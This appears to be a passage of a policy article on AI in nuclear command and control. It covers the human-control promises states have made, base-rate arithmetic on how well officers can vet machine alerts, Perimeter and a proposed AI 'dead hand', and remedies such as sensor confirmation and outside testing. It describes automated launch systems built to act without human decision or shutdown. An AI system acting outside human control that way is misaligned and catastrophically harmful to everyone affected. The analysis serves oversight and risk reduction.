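| American defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Yes, for carrying out the decision | No, apart from checking commanders' messages |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Not binding; no nuclear-armed state voted for it | Yes | Yes |
| NPT review, May 2026 | No agreed document | No | No |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Agreement to talk and to set up a channel | Apparently not | Apparently not |
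| Russia | No public promise about AI | Doctrine names the president | No |

### Six minutes with an answer nobody can check

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Suppose that a learned classifier has combined satellite data, radar data and reports, and concluded with 97 percent confidence that 40 missiles are on their way. Officers can read the score, but engineers would need days to work out how the software arrived at it, so the president orders a launch within the six minutes without that explanation.

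This keeps the promise as Biden and Xi worded it, because a human made the decision. It also keeps the British promise and complies with the American act, because the president had authority and people carried out the order.

The three-power promise of 2022 is harder to apply. The assessment was critical to informing the president, so it required both "human control" and "involvement". The officers who passed it on were involved, but they arguably did not control an assessment they had no way to reject, so on a strict reading the promise was broken. A government could answer that its officers were free to state low confidence. Nobody could settle the argument, because the paper does not define control. The UN resolution has the same problem, and Mennesson and Harjani ask what would count as oversight.

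One way to define control is to ask whether people treat true and false alerts differently. Suppose that a system produces *t* true alerts and *f* false ones a year. People pass on a share *a* of the true alerts and a share *b* of the false ones. The chance that an alert they pass on is real is then:

*t* × *a* / (*t* × *a* + *f* × *b*)

Take the invented figures from the calculation about crowded skies, 0.00099 true alerts and one false alert a year. If officers cannot examine the assessment, they might pass on 95 percent of both kinds:

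0.00099 × 0.95 / (0.00099 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1 percent

That is the same chance as before any human looked at the alert. If the officers stopped 99 of every 100 false alerts and still passed on 95 percent of true ones, the chance would rise to about 9 percent. A human in the loop therefore improves the assessment only if *b* is clearly lower than *a*.

Governments could measure how often crews pass on false alerts by planting some in exercises. By the 3/*p* rule, a crew would have to stop about 300 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it passes on fewer than one in 100. The exercises would also need realistic simulated attacks, since a crew that dismissed everything would stop every false alert. Such a test could show that a government's human control was inadequate, but the results would cover only the kinds of false alarm that somebody thought to plant, and crews may be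 more sceptical when they suspect an exercise.

Chatham House suggests extending the understanding between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states. This would help by ruling out the fully automatic systems some people have proposed, but it would not change the result in the six-minute example.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

None of these promises clearly covers AI that helps a country attack missiles before they leave the ground. American officials call such attacks "left of launch", because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. They include sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that assurances about a human in the loop have drawn attention away from AI that predicts launches and finds targets for these attacks.

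An air force might bomb a country's launchers because software wrongly predicted that the country was about to fire. Nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, but the country under attack might fear losing its missiles and fire those it has left. The New Republic relies on public documents and officials' statements, which are better evidence of interest in such systems than of how they work. Fella and Bumeder argue more cautiously that keeping humans in charge of the launch is necessary but not enough, because AI in conventional surveillance and targeting can make nuclear forces more vulnerable.

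### The case for an automatic response

The usual argument for automation is that an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they can give an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to deal with this danger, and the system entered service in 1985. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that, in flight, would broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

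Perimeter could reduce the danger of a false alarm. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and Moscow was destroyed. The sunlight that caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in 1983 could not have triggered Perimeter, because no warheads would have exploded. Detecting a nuclear explosion is also much easier than recognising an attack in advance, because engineers know from many tests what an explosion looks like. The remaining danger is that an accidental explosion and a communications failure might happen together while the system was on.

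Perimeter would probably satisfy the wording that Biden and Xi agreed on, since officers made the final decision. But a machine would have determined when they received the authority to launch, and they would have known very little about what was happening outside.

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand" in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. This AI-based system would detect an attack, choose from responses fixed in advance and direct the forces. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. The following month Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to add AI.

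Lowther and McGiffin's concern about time is reasonable, but their solution is far more dangerous than Perimeter. A system that responds while missiles are still in flight has to rely on the warning. It would turn a false alarm directly into a nuclear war, and nobody could show beforehand that it would identify a real attack. They based their argument on flight times and had no evidence that such software would work. The United States can also retaliate from submarines after an attack, so it has less need of this protection than a country whose whole force could be destroyed at once.

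Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a more aggressive use of automation. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it becomes more believable if a machine would carry it out regardless. They tested this in a survey of British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down.

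Schwartz and Horowitz regard automated nuclear launch systems as incredibly dangerous, so their result is a warning rather than a recommendation. It is good evidence that automation could make a threat more frightening. But they told participants that the system was automatic, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that nobody could switch it off. That would be difficult, because a government that valued its own survival would want to be able to do so.

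The machine would also have to recognise when NATO had come to Estonia's aid, which is much less clearly defined than a nuclear explosion. It might have to decide whether a supply convoy or a reconnaissance flight counted, and a wrong answer would start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

The survey helps explain why some countries avoid promising to keep humans in control. A government that relies on the fear of uncontrolled escalation to deter a stronger enemy gains from staying vague about AI, even if it does not intend to automate a launch.

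### Limits, confirmation, testing and shared data

A government that promises to reserve the launch decision for humans could also restrict AI in alert assessment. For example, it could allow machine-learning software to check for faulty sensors but not to report an attack. The Nautilus Institute has proposed a stricter limit, which would keep AI out of the most critical nuclear systems. Other countries could not verify either limit, because satellites cannot inspect code the way they can count missile silos. Meanwhile, the United States is buying more machine learning for missile warning.

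Mandatory confirmation would allow the software but restrict how its output could be used. No one could present an alert to a president as an attack until infrared satellites and radars had each detected it, using separate programs. This is stricter than the present American rule, which does not stop a president from acting before radar detection. The requirement would add a delay of about ten minutes, so it is easiest to accept for a country prepared to wait for the attack to land.

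Fella and Bumeder recommend outside testing by teams that play the enemy and try to break into AI-enabled nuclear systems. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular reviews of the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and for governments to say more about them in public. It says France already discusses such measures openly without revealing secrets. In 2021 the US Congress ordered such a review for American nuclear forces. Outside testers could run the exercises with planted alerts, but secrecy would limit who could do the work and what the public learned.

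In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, Crawford proposes 15 rules for nuclear command that nuclear and non-nuclear states could consider together. A shared code could at least define terms such as "control", which the existing promises do not define.

Rival states have had the most success agreeing to notify each other of launches. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have had an agreement to announce test launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. India and Pakistan signed an agreement on notifying missile tests in 2005, and China and Russia signed one in 2009. The United States and China have no such agreement, although China gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A notice helps only if it reaches the radar crew, and Norway's notice of a rocket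 launch in 1995 did not reach the Russian crew on duty.

Shared warning data would go further, because each side could ask what the other's sensors had detected. This worked once, around New Year 2000, when governments feared that old computers would misread the date and Russian officers joined American colleagues in Colorado to watch American warning data. The two countries agreed that year to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did. In a crisis, either side might send false data, so shared data would be more useful for explaining a research rocket or a test than for ruling out an attack by the country that supplied the data.

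| Remedy | What it requires | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in assessment | Rules for each task, which outsiders cannot verify | Nautilus Institute's engineering paper |
| Mandatory confirmation by two kinds of sensor | Separate software, and about ten minutes | Already part of American procedure, in a weaker form |
| Outside testing | Access to secret systems and realistic exercises | Fella and Bumeder; European Leadership Network, for regular reviews |
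| Launch notification | Notices that reach warning crews | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, in separate agreements |
| Shared warning data | A joint centre and trust in the other side's data | The United States and Russia in 2000, but not carried out |
| Giving up launch on warning | Forces and commanders that can survive an attack | Bläsius and Siekmann; Union of Concerned Scientists |

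### Giving up launch on warning

Bläsius and Siekmann propose that a country retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, not in response to a warning alone. A wrong assessment could still cause panic or a dangerous alert, but nobody would have to discover the error within minutes, because the absence of explosions would reveal it.

The objection to giving up prompt launch is that it weakens deterrence. If Russia knew that the United States would wait, it could hope to destroy the 400 American land-based missiles in their silos. It might also kill the president and cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. The possibility of a prompt launch makes such an attack look pointless, so removing that possibility might tempt an enemy to try.

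For the United States, the first part of the objection is weak. An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it:

400 × 2 = 800 warheads

That is more than half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side until it expired in February 2026. In return, the attacker would destroy 400 warheads, if each missile carries one, and still face several hundred more on submarines at sea. Supporters often say that the silos force an enemy to use up warheads, and this is true even if the missiles never launch on warning.

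The danger to the president and the communications links is more serious. Submarines deter an attack only if someone with authority can still send them an order. A country that gives up launch on warning therefore needs protected command posts, several ways of reaching its forces, and a clear line of succession. Perimeter was a Soviet attempt to solve the same problem. Future sensors might also make submarines easier to find, although Fella and Bumeder expect AI to help hide submarines as well as track them.

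The objection is much stronger for countries without a secure force at sea. China could use mobile missiles and submarines to make waiting safer, but these take years to build, and its leaders may doubt that enough of them would survive an American attack.

In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, while keeping the ability to do it. The missiles stayed ready to fire within minutes, so a president under pressure could still choose that option. Physical changes, such as storing warheads away from the missiles, would be a firmer restraint, but in a crisis both sides might race to put the warheads back.

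If a country simply promised to wait, no other country could verify the promise, and an enemy might not believe it. The promise would still protect the first country from acting on its own false alarms.
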